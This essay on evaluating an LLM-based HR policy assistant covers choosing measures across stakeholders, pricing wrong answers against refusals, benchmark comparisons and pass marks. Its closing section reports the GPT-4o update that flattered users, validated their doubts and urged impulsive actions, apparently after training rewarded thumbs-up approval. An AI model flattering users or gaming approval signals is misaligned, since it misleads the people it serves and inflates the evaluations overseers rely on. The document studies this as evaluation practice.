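The ratings below are invented. Each group rates four measures from 0 to 10 according to how willing it would be to judge the staff assistant by that measure alone. Retrieval hit rate is the share of questions for which the search returns a passage containing the answer.

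| Measure | Employer | Vendor | Users | Engineers | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 10 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 7.0 | 3 |
| Usefulness | 7 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 6.75 | 2 |
| Groundedness | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Retrieval hit rate | 2 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 4.75 | 1 |

Correctness has the highest mean rating, but the vendor rates it 3, perhaps because it doesn't want to be blamed for errors in the customer's documents. If the vendor can refuse to sign, a team that wants to avoid that would choose the measure with the highest minimum rating, which is groundedness.

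Groundedness wins even though no group likes it best. It is also convenient, because a judge can calculate it from the answer and the passages, so HR doesn't have to write a model answer for every question. Both facts help explain why tired people in a meeting might settle on it.

Users rate groundedness lower than any other group does, because a perfectly grounded answer may not help them. If no users are in the room, everyone there rates it 7. Groundedness then has both the highest mean and the highest minimum, and looks like an easy consensus. P15 mentioned designers, product managers, technical people and AI engineers at her session, but no users.

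Choosing by the minimum also gives a lot of power to whichever group objects most strongly. If the users lowered their rating of groundedness from 5 to 2, correctness would have the highest minimum, and the vendor would have to accept a measure it rated 3. One group's 5 may also not mean the same as another's. The ratings are more useful for finding out who objects and why than for making the decision.

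The objection behind a low rating can also be easy to resolve. If the vendor objects to correctness only because outdated documents cause some errors, the company can record those errors separately as its own responsibility. The vendor might then rate correctness 7, which would give correctness a higher minimum rating than groundedness.

### One number or several

P2, a data scientist working on content moderation, told van der Maden and colleagues that her team picked the F1 score because showing precision and recall separately "doesn't help people understand". She wanted "one number that can be understood", even by people who didn't know what an F1 score was.

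A manager with five minutes will look at one number but may ignore six. A single number also makes it harder for people to pick whichever result suits them after the test. And if the number goes down, everyone knows something has got worse.

People who see only an F1 score may not know whether precision or recall has got worse. A moderation system with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90 has the same F1 as one with those figures reversed. The first flags more harmless posts, and the second misses more harmful ones. People answerable for different mistakes would want to know which system they had.

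The wider FACTS benchmark has the same difficulty. Cheng and colleagues average four tests into one "FACTS Score", though they say that analysing them separately gives the most complete picture. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8 against 62.1 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the older model scored higher on grounding, 74.2 to 69.0. A company choosing between the two for a document assistant could easily have picked the wrong one from the average. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announcement discussed the newer model's overall lead and its gains in search and recall, but showed the drop in grounding only in a table.

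The invented ratings also support using several measures, assuming a group is satisfied if the list includes at least one measure it values. If the list includes correctness, usefulness and retrieval hit rate, the highest rating any of them gets is 10 from the employer, 8 from the vendor, 10 from the users and 10 from the engineers. Every group does better than it would with groundedness alone, a compromise that was necessary only because the team had insisted on a single number.

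That assumption is optimistic. The vendor may still object to including correctness, and several measures can give conflicting results. Somebody also has to pay for the evaluation, and correctness and usefulness take more human time to assess than groundedness. A small team can probably manage about three or four measures at most.

The staff assistant's team could keep a headline number without averaging by reporting the share of answers that pass all three checks: the passages support every statement, the rule is current and correct, and the reply answers the question. This copies the FACTS approach and adds the check that FACTS lacks. A manager can understand the number without knowing any formula, and an evasive answer can't raise it.

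The separate results should appear below the headline number, which is the share of answers that pass every check. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 90 pass the first check, 85 the second and 80 the third. The number that pass all three could be anywhere from 55, if no answer fails more than one check, to 80, if the failures overlap as much as possible. The employer can use the headline number to see how often an employee gets a good answer, and the engineers can use the separate results to see where to look for problems. Retrieval hit rate can go in the engineers' own report.

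### Checking the measure against what people wanted

A measure that everyone approves can still give a misleading result. *When LLM-as-Judge Metrics and User Preferences Diverge* (Pasquali, 2025) describes a system that users preferred more than 70% of the time, although an automatic metric rated only 55% of its answers as correct.

The team looked into it and found that the metric was penalising the system for giving too much information. It compared each answer with a reference answer, and any extra fact counted as an error, even if it was true. Pasquali says the metric was inspired by Ragas. Ragas' *Answer Correctness* page gives the factual part of its own version as:

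$$F_1 = \frac{TP}{TP + 0.5 \times (FP + FN)}$$

TP is the number of facts that the answer shares with the reference, FP is the number of extra facts in the answer, and FN is the number of facts missing from it. Ragas combines the score calculated from these counts with a score for similarity of meaning. Pasquali's metric may have differed in its details.

Suppose HR's reference answer has two facts: the limit is five days, and staff must use them by 31 March. A reply that gives both and adds three true facts about how to apply scores 2/(2 + 1.5), or about 0.57. A reply that gives the limit but leaves out the deadline scores higher, at 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, even though it could cause someone to lose five days of leave.

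Pasquali's team switched to a metric that sorts answers into four types: those that are equivalent to the expert's answer, those that are consistent with it but less complete, those that are consistent with it but add information, and those that disagree with it. With this metric, accuracy rose to 78%.

The 78% is the share of answers that are factually acceptable, and the 70% is how often people preferred the system to an alternative. The figures are close, but there is no reason for them to match. A system with 55% of its answers correct could win 70% of comparisons if the alternative was worse. The gap was a good reason to investigate, but what the team found about the extra facts is better evidence. Pasquali doesn't report how many answers or users were involved, so this is a useful warning but not much more.

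Users can prefer an answer for bad reasons, so Pasquali's conclusion that their preferences matter more than any model judge goes too far for a policy assistant. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of AI search tools, found that people favoured responses with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped a response almost as much as supporting ones, and contradictory ones had no significant effect. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found more discerning preferences in its data on research questions, where people preferred fewer but more varied citations and penalised responses whose citations didn't match the reference list.

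Either way, if the staff assistant's team had checked groundedness only against users' preferences, an outdated answer with a neat link to its source might have scored very well.

It makes more sense to check the measure against each group's original fear. The team can take thirty answers with perfect groundedness scores, add a few deliberately broken ones, and ask each group to look for the failure it cares about:

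| Group | What to check |
|---|---|
| Employer | How many of the thirty give a rule that HR says is wrong? |
| Users | How many leave an employee still needing to ask HR? |
| Vendor | Do any contain something it wouldn't want a customer to post online? |
| Engineers | When they remove the right passage from the search results and the model answers anyway, does the score fall? |

Thirty answers won't give a precise failure rate, but they are enough to expose a large gap. If HR finds six wrong rules among the thirty, the measure the employer agreed to doesn't cover the failure it fears most, and the evaluation needs a separate check for correctness.

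## Weighing wrong answers against missing ones

Suppose the evaluation now checks whether each rule is correct, and the vendor responds by making the staff assistant more cautious. It states fewer false rules and sends more people to HR. The employer thinks the assistant has improved, while the users think it has got worse. They understand each other's terms and may have read the same results, but they disagree about how many useful answers are worth giving up to avoid one wrong one.

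A single number can express how many missing answers a group considers as bad as one wrong answer. A team can use each group's number to work out which product that group should prefer and whether the disagreement between groups affects the choice. The numbers won't make the groups agree.

### Two models with the same score

The AA-Omniscience benchmark illustrates the problem well, because in November 2026 two leading models had almost the same overall score for opposite reasons.

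The current version of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, according to Artificial Analysis's published methodology. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* how the original test worked. The model gets no documents or search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the correct answer to a question about the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place, is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

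The hallucination rate, as before, is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that weren't correct. The benchmark's other two figures are:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{all questions}}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Accuracy and the hallucination rate have different denominators, so comparing them directly is misleading. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions it didn't get right. For Claude Fable 5.1, that is 0.700 × 31.6%, or about 22.1%.

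| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.4% | 48.3% |
| Hallucination rate | 70.0% | 4.3% |
| Net score | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 22.1% | 2.2% |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 9.5% | 49.5% |

The figures in the first three rows are second-hand but credible. Both net scores match the formula, and Fable's figures are close to the 67.2% accuracy and 72.6% hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September for the earlier set of questions.

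Fable 5.1 gives ten times as many wrong answers as Argon, while Argon fails to give a full answer to half the questions. Their net scores are equal because each wrong answer loses one point. Jackson and colleagues took the idea of a penalty from Wei and colleagues and made it equal to the reward for a correct answer. That is a reasonable default for a public leaderboard, but few employers or users would choose exactly that penalty.

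### Putting a price on a wrong answer

Let *k* be the cost of a wrong answer, measured in right answers. If a system gets *R* per cent of questions right and *W* per cent wrong, and a refusal counts as zero, its score is:

$$\text{score} = R - kW$$

For the staff assistant, a team could estimate *k* by dividing the minutes a wrong answer wastes by the minutes a right answer saves. Suppose a right answer saves an employee ten minutes compared with asking HR. An employee who gets a wrong expense code and notices immediately loses two minutes, so *k* is 0.2. A wrong leave limit might take the employee, a manager and an HR officer a combined 100 minutes to sort out, which makes *k* 10. An employer that also fears a legal claim would set *k* higher.

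Users may object that a refusal isn't worth zero, because it wastes their time. The method can handle this as long as people measure both right and wrong answers against a refusal. If being sent to HR takes five minutes longer than the team had assumed, a right answer saves 15 minutes and a wrong one is only 95 minutes worse than a refusal. *k* then falls from 10 to about 6.3.

Here are the scores of the two models for three values of *k*:

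| | Fable 5.1 | Argon |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.2 (a user who checks quickly) | 64.0 | 47.9 |
| *k* = 1 (the benchmark's net score) | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| *k* = 10 (an employer facing liability) | −152.8 | 26.1 |

The preferred model changes where the two scores are equal:

$$k = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{W_1 - W_2} = \frac{68.4 - 48.3}{22.1 - 2.2} \approx 1.01$$

Fable 5.1 is the better choice for anyone whose *k* is below 1.01, and Argon is better for anyone above it. This makes the discussion much easier, because people only have to decide whether a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, not whether it cancels out 8 right answers or 12.

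### When a better model comes out

Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. It beats Fable 5.1 on both measures. On this evidence, the employer and the users should both prefer it to the older model, whatever their *k*.

They may still disagree about Argon. Fable 5.2 gives 30.7 points more right answers than Argon and about 9.8 points more wrong ones, so Argon now scores higher only when *k* is above about 3.1. The published figures are whole numbers, so this threshold could be anywhere from 2.9 to 3.4. An engineer with a *k* of 2, who would have picked Argon over Fable 5.1, now picks Fable 5.2. The employer with a *k* of 10 still prefers Argon, which scores 26.1 to Fable 5.2's −41. The user with a *k* of 0.2 still prefers Fable, which scores 76.6 to Argon's 47.9.

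The better model therefore reduces the disagreement but doesn't end it. Accepting a Fable model instead of Argon used to lower this employer's score by 179 points on its own scale, and now lowers it by 67. But accepting Argon now lowers the user's score by 29 points, up from 16. A model that gets 79% right would satisfy everyone only if it got no more than 2.2% of all questions wrong. That is a hallucination rate of about 11%, compared with about 57% for Fable 5.2.

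That could happen fairly soon. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. The top score is now 67, and the questions are harder, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

Not every new release is better for everyone, though. On the earlier set of questions, Fable 5.1 had the same net score as its predecessor, Fable 5, because, according to Artificial Analysis, its higher accuracy and greater tendency to hallucinate cancelled out. Based on the published rates, Fable 5.1 got 1.8 points more right and 1.8 points more wrong. A user would call that an upgrade, but an employer with a *k* of 10 would be about 16 points worse off. A company whose vendor replaces the model under the staff assistant should check the rates of both right and wrong answers, even if the vendor truthfully reports that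 accuracy has gone up.

### How sure the assistant should be

The same *k* determines when a system should answer at all. Suppose it has an answer with probability *p* of being right. On average, giving that answer is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), and refusing is worth zero. It should therefore answer only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

| Cost of a wrong answer, *k* | Answer only if more than this sure |
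|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3.1 | 76% |
| 10 | 91% |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose a similar rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but start from a confidence target instead of a penalty. They argue that language models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each test. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* sure, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. If the penalty is *k*, solving for *t* gives *k*/(1 + *k*), so the two rules are identical.

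Kalai and colleagues point out that when the threshold is explicit, one model might adjust its behaviour to it and come out best at every level. When the threshold is hidden, no single model can be best for everyone unless it is always right.

This weakens the comparison between Fable and Argon. AA-Omniscience's instructions say that refusing is better than being wrong, but not how much better. Fable 5.1 scored −152.8 with ten points deducted for each mistake, a penalty its instructions didn't mention. If they had said to answer only when at least 91% sure, it might have refused many more questions. The staff assistant's team should therefore ask the vendor to test one model with several different instructions before anyone argues about switching to another.

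This will help only if the system's confidence estimates are accurate. Suppose it answers whenever it estimates its chance of being right at 95%, but those answers are right only 80% of the time. With a *k* of 10, each one scores 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 on average, which is worse than sending the employee to HR. The team can check the estimates by collecting high-confidence answers and having HR count how many are right.

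A system can also score well by never answering. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36 at launch. None of the real models came close to this, and even the one that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. With a *k* of 10, however, a model that never answers scores higher than both versions of Fable. If wrong answers really do that much harm, a system that gets 12% of questions wrong is worse than one that never answers. The staff assistant should do much better, because it has the policy documents to work from and most of its questions are easy.

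### Weights that don't mean what they seem to

Many teams would rather give each measure a weight and add up the weighted scores. If the measures are the shares of right and wrong answers, this is equivalent to choosing *k*. For example, a weight of 1 on right answers and −3 on wrong ones is the same as a *k* of 3. But people tend to pick weights by how important each measure sounds, without asking how many right answers they would give up to avoid one wrong answer.

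Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index also uses a weighted sum, combining nine evaluations. AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and the "non-hallucination rate" (1 minus the hallucination rate) makes up 5%. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed weights of 8% and 4%, so accuracy has counted twice as much as the non-hallucination rate in both versions.

Argon beats Fable 5.1, the more accurate model, even though these weights seem to favour accuracy. Fable 5.1 gets 6.8 points for accuracy and 1.5 for not hallucinating, a total of 8.3. Argon gets 4.8 for each, a total of 9.6. Argon therefore leads by 1.3 points, although the two models have almost identical net scores.

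The changing denominator of the hallucination rate causes this problem, and it can also have a stranger effect. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 30 questions it had previously declined and made the same mistakes as before. Its accuracy would rise to 69.4%. But its hallucination rate would also rise, to 72.3%, because the same number of wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The two measures' combined contribution to the index would fall slightly, from 8.340 to 8.326, even though the model knew more and made no extra mistakes.

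The effect is tiny and probably doesn't change any rankings in a nine-part index. But a team designing its own score should avoid the problem by weighting shares of all answers.

In a weighted sum, enough success elsewhere can also offset any fault. With a *k* of 3, thirty correct expense codes make up for ten false leave limits. Some groups will never accept that trade-off, and they usually want a minimum standard that other results can't offset.

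### Floors, caps and zeros

With a floor, the team sets a minimum on one measure, or a cap if that measure counts something bad, and then picks the product that does best on another. If the employer caps wrong answers at 5%, only Argon of the three models qualifies. If the cap is 15%, Fable 5.2 also qualifies, and it wins because it has more right answers.

The advantage of setting a limit is that nobody has to agree on *k*. The employer names the most wrong answers it can tolerate, and the users get the most helpful product within that limit. The result depends heavily on which group sets the limit, though. If the users insist on at least 60% right answers and the team then minimises wrong ones, Fable 5.2 wins, even if the employer finds its 12% wrong answers unacceptable. If both groups set limits, at 5% wrong and 60% right, no model qualifies, and the team learns that it needs to change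 the instructions, look at other products or relax a limit.

A cap can also pass one product and fail another with nearly the same failure rate. If wrong answers are capped at 5%, a product with 4.9% passes and one with 5.1% fails, even if the second answers twice as many questions and the gap is well within the margin of error. So a cap suits failures that someone can't tolerate. A cap that can stop a release is called a blocking criterion.

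Another approach is to give work a score of zero if it contains a serious fault. In AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index, an AI agent works with simulated business software. According to Artificial Analysis, the agent scores zero on any task in which it breaks a guardrail, however many objectives it completes. An agent that does nothing also scores zero, so *k* is zero for harm compared with inaction. An agent with a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of breaking a guardrail would therefore score higher on average by acting than by doing nothing.

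The headline number suggested earlier for the staff assistant, the share of answers that pass every check, has the same weakness. If one version gives 80 good answers and 20 that state false rules, and another gives 80 good answers and 20 referrals to HR, both score 80%. The employer would care a great deal about that difference, so the headline number needs the share of wrong answers next to it.

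### Reporting the counts separately

The simplest report gives three counts. Suppose the vendor offers two system prompts for the staff assistant, and the team tries both on the same 200 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold prompt | 176 | 16 | 8 |
| Cautious prompt | 156 | 4 | 40 |

In these invented figures, "please contact HR" counts as right when the documents don't contain the answer, because otherwise the assistant would lose credit for doing what HR wanted. Every answer in the last column is therefore a needless referral.

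Separate counts of wrong and missing answers keep everyone's concern visible. They can settle easy cases, such as Fable 5.2 against Fable 5.1, in which one option is better on both measures. They don't settle harder cases, and the person with the most authority may look only at the number they care about.

It helps to state the value of *k* at which the choice of prompt changes. The bold prompt gives 20 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones, so that value is 20/12, or about 1.7. To spare people such as HR officers the algebra, the team can ask each group, "Would you give up five right answers to avoid three wrong ones, if all eight people had to ask HR instead?"

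Reporting the counts and the switch point, with a cap on anything intolerable, is probably the best arrangement for a small team. It takes a few minutes more than a weighted score and hides much less. But it depends on *k* being meaningful, and there are serious objections to that assumption.

### One price for every question

A wrong room number and a wrong leave limit don't do equal harm. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), it made a similar distinction between kinds of work, saying that models should never make up factual information but that attempts that might not work can be useful when someone is coding a new feature. A programmer can run the code and see whether it fails.

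Using one *k* for everything can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the team uses a *k* of 5 throughout to be safe. The bold prompt then scores 176 − 80, or 96, and the cautious prompt scores 156 − 20, or 136.

But someone reads the wrong answers. Twelve of the bold prompt's 16 mistakes are trivial, such as room numbers and form names, and deserve a *k* of 0.5. The other four are false leave limits, which deserve the full 5. The cautious prompt makes the same four mistakes about leave and avoids the trivial ones. The scores become:

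- Bold prompt: 176 − (12 × 0.5) − (4 × 5) = 150
- Cautious prompt: 156 − (4 × 5) = 136

The bold prompt now wins. All that extra caution sent 32 more people to HR and didn't prevent a single serious error.

The solution is to use two or three categories of question, each with its own *k*. The confidence needed to answer can then vary with *k*. At a *k* of 0.5, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 33% sure, and at a *k* of 5, only when it is more than 83% sure. More than three categories would be hard to justify, because people's estimates of *k* aren't precise enough.

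*k* also depends on who is asking. The value of 0.2 is based on the assumption that the user will notice a mistake quickly. That is plausible for an expense code that the payments system rejects, but an employee who asks about the leave limit usually can't tell that the answer is wrong. Users who give a low *k* for leave questions may be underestimating their own risk, and the team should show them a few convincing wrong answers before accepting their figure.

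### What if people exaggerate?

Once a group's value of *k* affects the decision, the group has a reason to exaggerate it, and averaging the values favours whoever wants a bigger number. Suppose four groups name these values: the employer 10, HR 3, engineers 1 and users 0.2. The average is 3.55, just above the point where Argon overtakes Fable 5.2. If the employer claims 100 instead of 10, the average jumps to about 26. If the users lower their figure to zero, the average falls by only 0.05.

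The median is harder to manipulate. Here it is 2, halfway between HR's figure and the engineers', and it stays at 2 if the employer says 100. But the median points to Fable 5.2, while the average of the same honest figures points to Argon, so the arithmetic alone doesn't settle the choice. An extreme figure from the employer also wouldn't move the median even if the employer really did face a ruinous lawsuit.

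Testing people's claims about *k* is better than looking for a perfect formula. An employer who says *k* is 10 implies that it would rather have no assistant than one that gives 79 right answers for every 12 wrong ones, because that record breaks even when *k* is 79/12, or about 6.6. If the employer is happy to keep using a product with that record, its real *k* is lower than it says.

Past cases can also help check an estimate. If HR spent an average of 40 minutes correcting each misunderstanding about leave last year, a claim of ten hours per mistake needs an explanation. There may be a good one, since a rare tribunal case could account for most of that time.

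Nobody knows how often people exaggerate in these discussions. They have a clear incentive to, but a manager who names a high figure may just be frightened.

### Who gets the wrong answers

An overall error rate can look acceptable even when a small group receives most of the wrong answers. The cautious prompt gave four wrong answers out of 200, or 2%, which would satisfy a 5% cap. If part-time staff asked 20 of the 200 questions and received all four wrong answers, their error rate would be 20% and everyone else's would be zero.

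Changing *k* can't reveal this, because the formula counts wrong answers regardless of who received them. The team has to break down the results by type of employee and apply the cap to each. Twenty questions are also too few for a reliable estimate. With four errors out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, so the team should include more questions from part-time staff than their share of the workforce would suggest.

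The breakdown should at least cover the people for whom the rules are different, since a general answer is most likely to be wrong for them. It doesn't have to cover every group.

The groups in the negotiation face a similar problem. Right answers save employees and HR a little time each, while the harm from a false leave limit may fall almost entirely on one person. Setting *k* to 10 means accepting that ten people saving ten minutes each makes up for one person losing 100 minutes. Some teams will accept that. Five lost days of leave are much harder to justify, and a cap or a promise to honour the wrong answer would be fairer than a higher *k*. If the company lets employees keep any leave that the assistant wrongly promised them, the employer bears the loss and also has the power to reduce it.

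### Speed and expense

A system can often gain accuracy by taking longer and costing more, so someone will want the score to include time and cost. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page compares the model's effort settings, which control how much it works on a problem before answering. The lowest setting scores 38 on the Intelligence Index at $4.47 a task, and the best-scoring one scores 50 at $10.85. The index is mostly long professional jobs, so a question about leave would cost far less.

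Raising a model's effort setting may help little with simple factual questions. On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.2 gets 77% right at its "high" setting and 79% at "max", and its net score rises from 64 to 67. An employee waiting for an expense code might reasonably prefer the faster answer.

Prices can also change faster than evaluations do. At launch, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's cost at $1.99 per index task, compared with $3.26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But that price included a 50% introductory discount, and without it Argon would cost $3.98. If a weighted score includes price, the top-ranked model could change when the discount ends.

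For speed and price, limits work better than weights. Users can say how many seconds they will wait, and the employer can say how much it will pay per question. Within those limits, the team can usually ignore speed and price, since saving half a second doesn't make up for a false answer about leave.

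## Setting pass marks and deciding what a bad score leads to

A team can agree on what to measure and how to weigh it and still not know what to do with the result. P15's colleagues had settled on groundedness because it was the option they rejected least. She then asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?"

An AI engineer told van der Maden and colleagues that the developers didn't want to say what a bad score would lead to. She kept pushing for a plan, but the best she got was "we'll monitor for trends". Nobody answered when she asked whether they would pull the product. She thought they might "just ignore it if we don't like it".

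The team had no pass mark, so nobody could say whether 0.5 was bad. It also hadn't agreed what a bad score would lead to, so getting one wouldn't have changed anything. Groundedness may have been easy to accept partly because agreeing to it committed nobody to doing anything. One person might think the product should be switched off at 0.5, and another that it should be monitored. If they discover that they disagree only after the score arrives, each will already know which answer suits them.

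### The results-actionability gap

Van der Maden and colleagues use the term "results-actionability gap" for when a team has evaluation results but can't turn them into improvements. Seventeen of their 19 interviewees described this problem, more than described any other challenge.

Feedback can be ambiguous. The woman who found P14's training chatbot patronising gave the team valid feedback, but they could have responded by changing the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. A thumbs-down is even less informative. P16 complained that in legal research, where an answer can go wrong in very specific ways, users can't indicate which failure occurred with such simple signals. Some teams therefore add a menu of likely reasons. For the staff assistant, "wrong", "didn't answer my question", "too long" and "I can't tell if this applies to me" would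 probably be enough.

The other cause is that people can't trace a failure to a component. P18 described getting a score of 4.6 out of ten without knowing why. P8 said the problem was sometimes a combination of six things, so the team had to write a whole new set of tests to find it. P8 also said that when findings like these came late in a project, the response was "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later."

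P15's story doesn't fit either cause very well. Even if the engineers had known which component produced the 0.5, they wouldn't have known whether to pull the product. The gap seems to cover two problems, deciding what to change and deciding who has to act. Better diagnosis helps only with the first, and the count of 17 doesn't show how many teams had the second.

### Finding the part that failed

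For a product as simple as the staff assistant, an engineer can often narrow down the cause of a bad answer in a few minutes:

1. Look for the correct rule in the policy documents. If it is missing, or an old version sits beside the new one, HR needs to fix the documents.
2. Look at the passages that the search returned. If the right one isn't there, the search is the first suspect.
3. Give the model the right passage by hand and ask the question several times. If the answer is still wrong, the problem is probably the model or the system prompt.
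4. Compare the model's original answer with the one the employee saw. If they differ, look at the output filter.

Suppose the team traces ten bad answers to their causes. Five came from last year's policy, three from a failed search, one from a misread passage, and one from a filter that blocked a correct reply. Deleting the old policy is the obvious first step, but the team couldn't have known that from a score of "95% correct".

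The three remedies that van der Maden and colleagues propose are also mostly about diagnosis. The remedies come from the more successful teams and related work, and the study didn't test them.

The first remedy is called *evaluation-by-design*. Before testing starts, the team writes down each component's most likely failure, how to detect it, and what they could adjust in response. A company that buys its assistant can do this too, although it may have to ask the vendor what can be adjusted.

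The second, *continuous sense-making*, means keeping a shared log, meeting for half an hour a week, and having experts explain why an answer fails instead of just marking it wrong. P6's team said that keeping such records saved weeks. The paper also says that a team's tenth project will take a fraction of the evaluation effort of its first, but gives no measurements to support this.

The third is to change one thing at a time, measure the effect, and record whether to keep the change. This takes little work and is usually sensible, but it can miss faults that have two causes. Suppose the exception for part-time staff is in a second passage, the search returns only one passage, and the system prompt limits answers to one sentence. An engineer who tried each change separately would undo both, because returning a second passage doesn't help if the answer has no room for the exception, and allowing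 longer answers doesn't help if the model never receives it.

Measuring the effect of a change also requires a test that is large enough to detect it, and many aren't.

### What 200 questions can establish

As with the test for leaks, getting none of 200 questions wrong still allows a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. The general formula for the highest rate compatible with no errors in *n* questions, at 95% confidence, is:

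$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Now suppose it gets 10 of the 200 wrong, an observed rate $\hat{p}$ of 5%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence (*z* = 1.96), the range is 2.7% to 9.0%. If the pass mark is a true error rate of 5%, this result can't show whether the assistant meets it.

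The team could pass any product with up to 10 errors in 200. Or it could insist on being 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, which allows only 4 errors. The chance of passing depends heavily on which rule it picks:

| True error rate | Passes with up to 10 errors | Passes with up to 4 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | More than 99% | 63% |
| 5% | 58% | 3% |
| 8% | 7% | Less than 0.1% |

The employer will prefer the strict rule, because it almost never lets a bad product through. The vendor can fairly object that more than a third of the time, the rule would fail a product whose true error rate is 2%. A larger test helps both. With 1,000 questions, the strict rule allows 38 errors, and a product with a 2% error rate would almost certainly pass.

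These figures also show why "we'll monitor for trends" is a weak plan. If the true error rate stays at 5% and the team tries 200 new questions every week, it will usually find between 4 and 16 errors, or 2% to 8%. People would then find explanations for rises that were due to chance.

Repeated attempts are a problem too. A product with a true rate of 5% has a 58% chance of passing the lenient rule on one attempt, but a 93% chance of passing at least once in three. The team should therefore retest only after changing something, use new questions, and keep the failed results on record.

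All of this assumes that the questions are a random sample of what staff ask and that HR marks the answers correctly. If an engineer made up the questions, the real uncertainty is larger than any of these intervals.

### When the employer demands no hallucinations

P16's employer cared most about avoiding hallucinations, and many managers would like the pass mark to be zero hallucinations. No test can show that the rate is zero. If managers meant the demand literally, the cost ratio *k* would have no upper limit, so the assistant should never answer anything.

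A pass mark of zero errors can also make a test less strict, because the easiest way to find no errors is to ask fewer questions. A product that is wrong 1% of the time has an 82% chance of answering 20 questions without an error, but only a 13% chance of answering 200 without one. An employer who requires zero errors without specifying the number of questions gives the vendor a good reason to suggest a short test.

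The demand is more useful if it states both the number of errors allowed and the number of questions tested, such as "no false leave limits in 300 questions about leave". Passing that test would be reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without an error, which is 50 hours of work if HR needs a minute to check each answer. Even that result allows for one false answer a month if staff ask 1,000 questions a month.

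The employer therefore has to plan for some false answers whatever the test shows. It can require a link to the current policy with every answer about leave, or promise to honour whatever the assistant tells employees. Either would probably protect them better than adding another 2,000 questions to the test.

It also helps to know how often people get these questions wrong now. P12 told van der Maden and colleagues that she didn't know what good looked like before a release, and another team couldn't tell whether 40% was good or bad. HR could check 100 of its old replies about leave. If 4 were wrong, demanding perfection would hold the software to a much higher standard than the staff. That might still be justified, because one outdated document can lead the assistant to repeat the same mistake to hundreds of people, but the employer would have to argue for it.

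### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

Sometimes every score looks fine but people who have tried the product are still uneasy. This happened at OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of it.

OpenAI reviewed updates in four ways. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of tasks in areas such as maths, coding and personality. Expert staff talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used the tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

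The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to please and agree with the user, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but had no test for it in its launch process.

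OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' comments, but launched it because users had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

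OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model during training for responses that earned a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing one change at a time can miss such combined effects.

Thumbs-up ratings were also among the measures in the A/B tests. OpenAI doesn't say this, but a model that has learned to win approval is likely to do well on a test that partly measures approval, so the good A/B results were weaker evidence than they seemed.

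OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as issues that can block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.

We can't tell whether OpenAI should have trusted its testers, because the company doesn't report how many of them were uneasy, or how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If they have vague doubts about half of all updates, blocking every one of those would be unreasonable.

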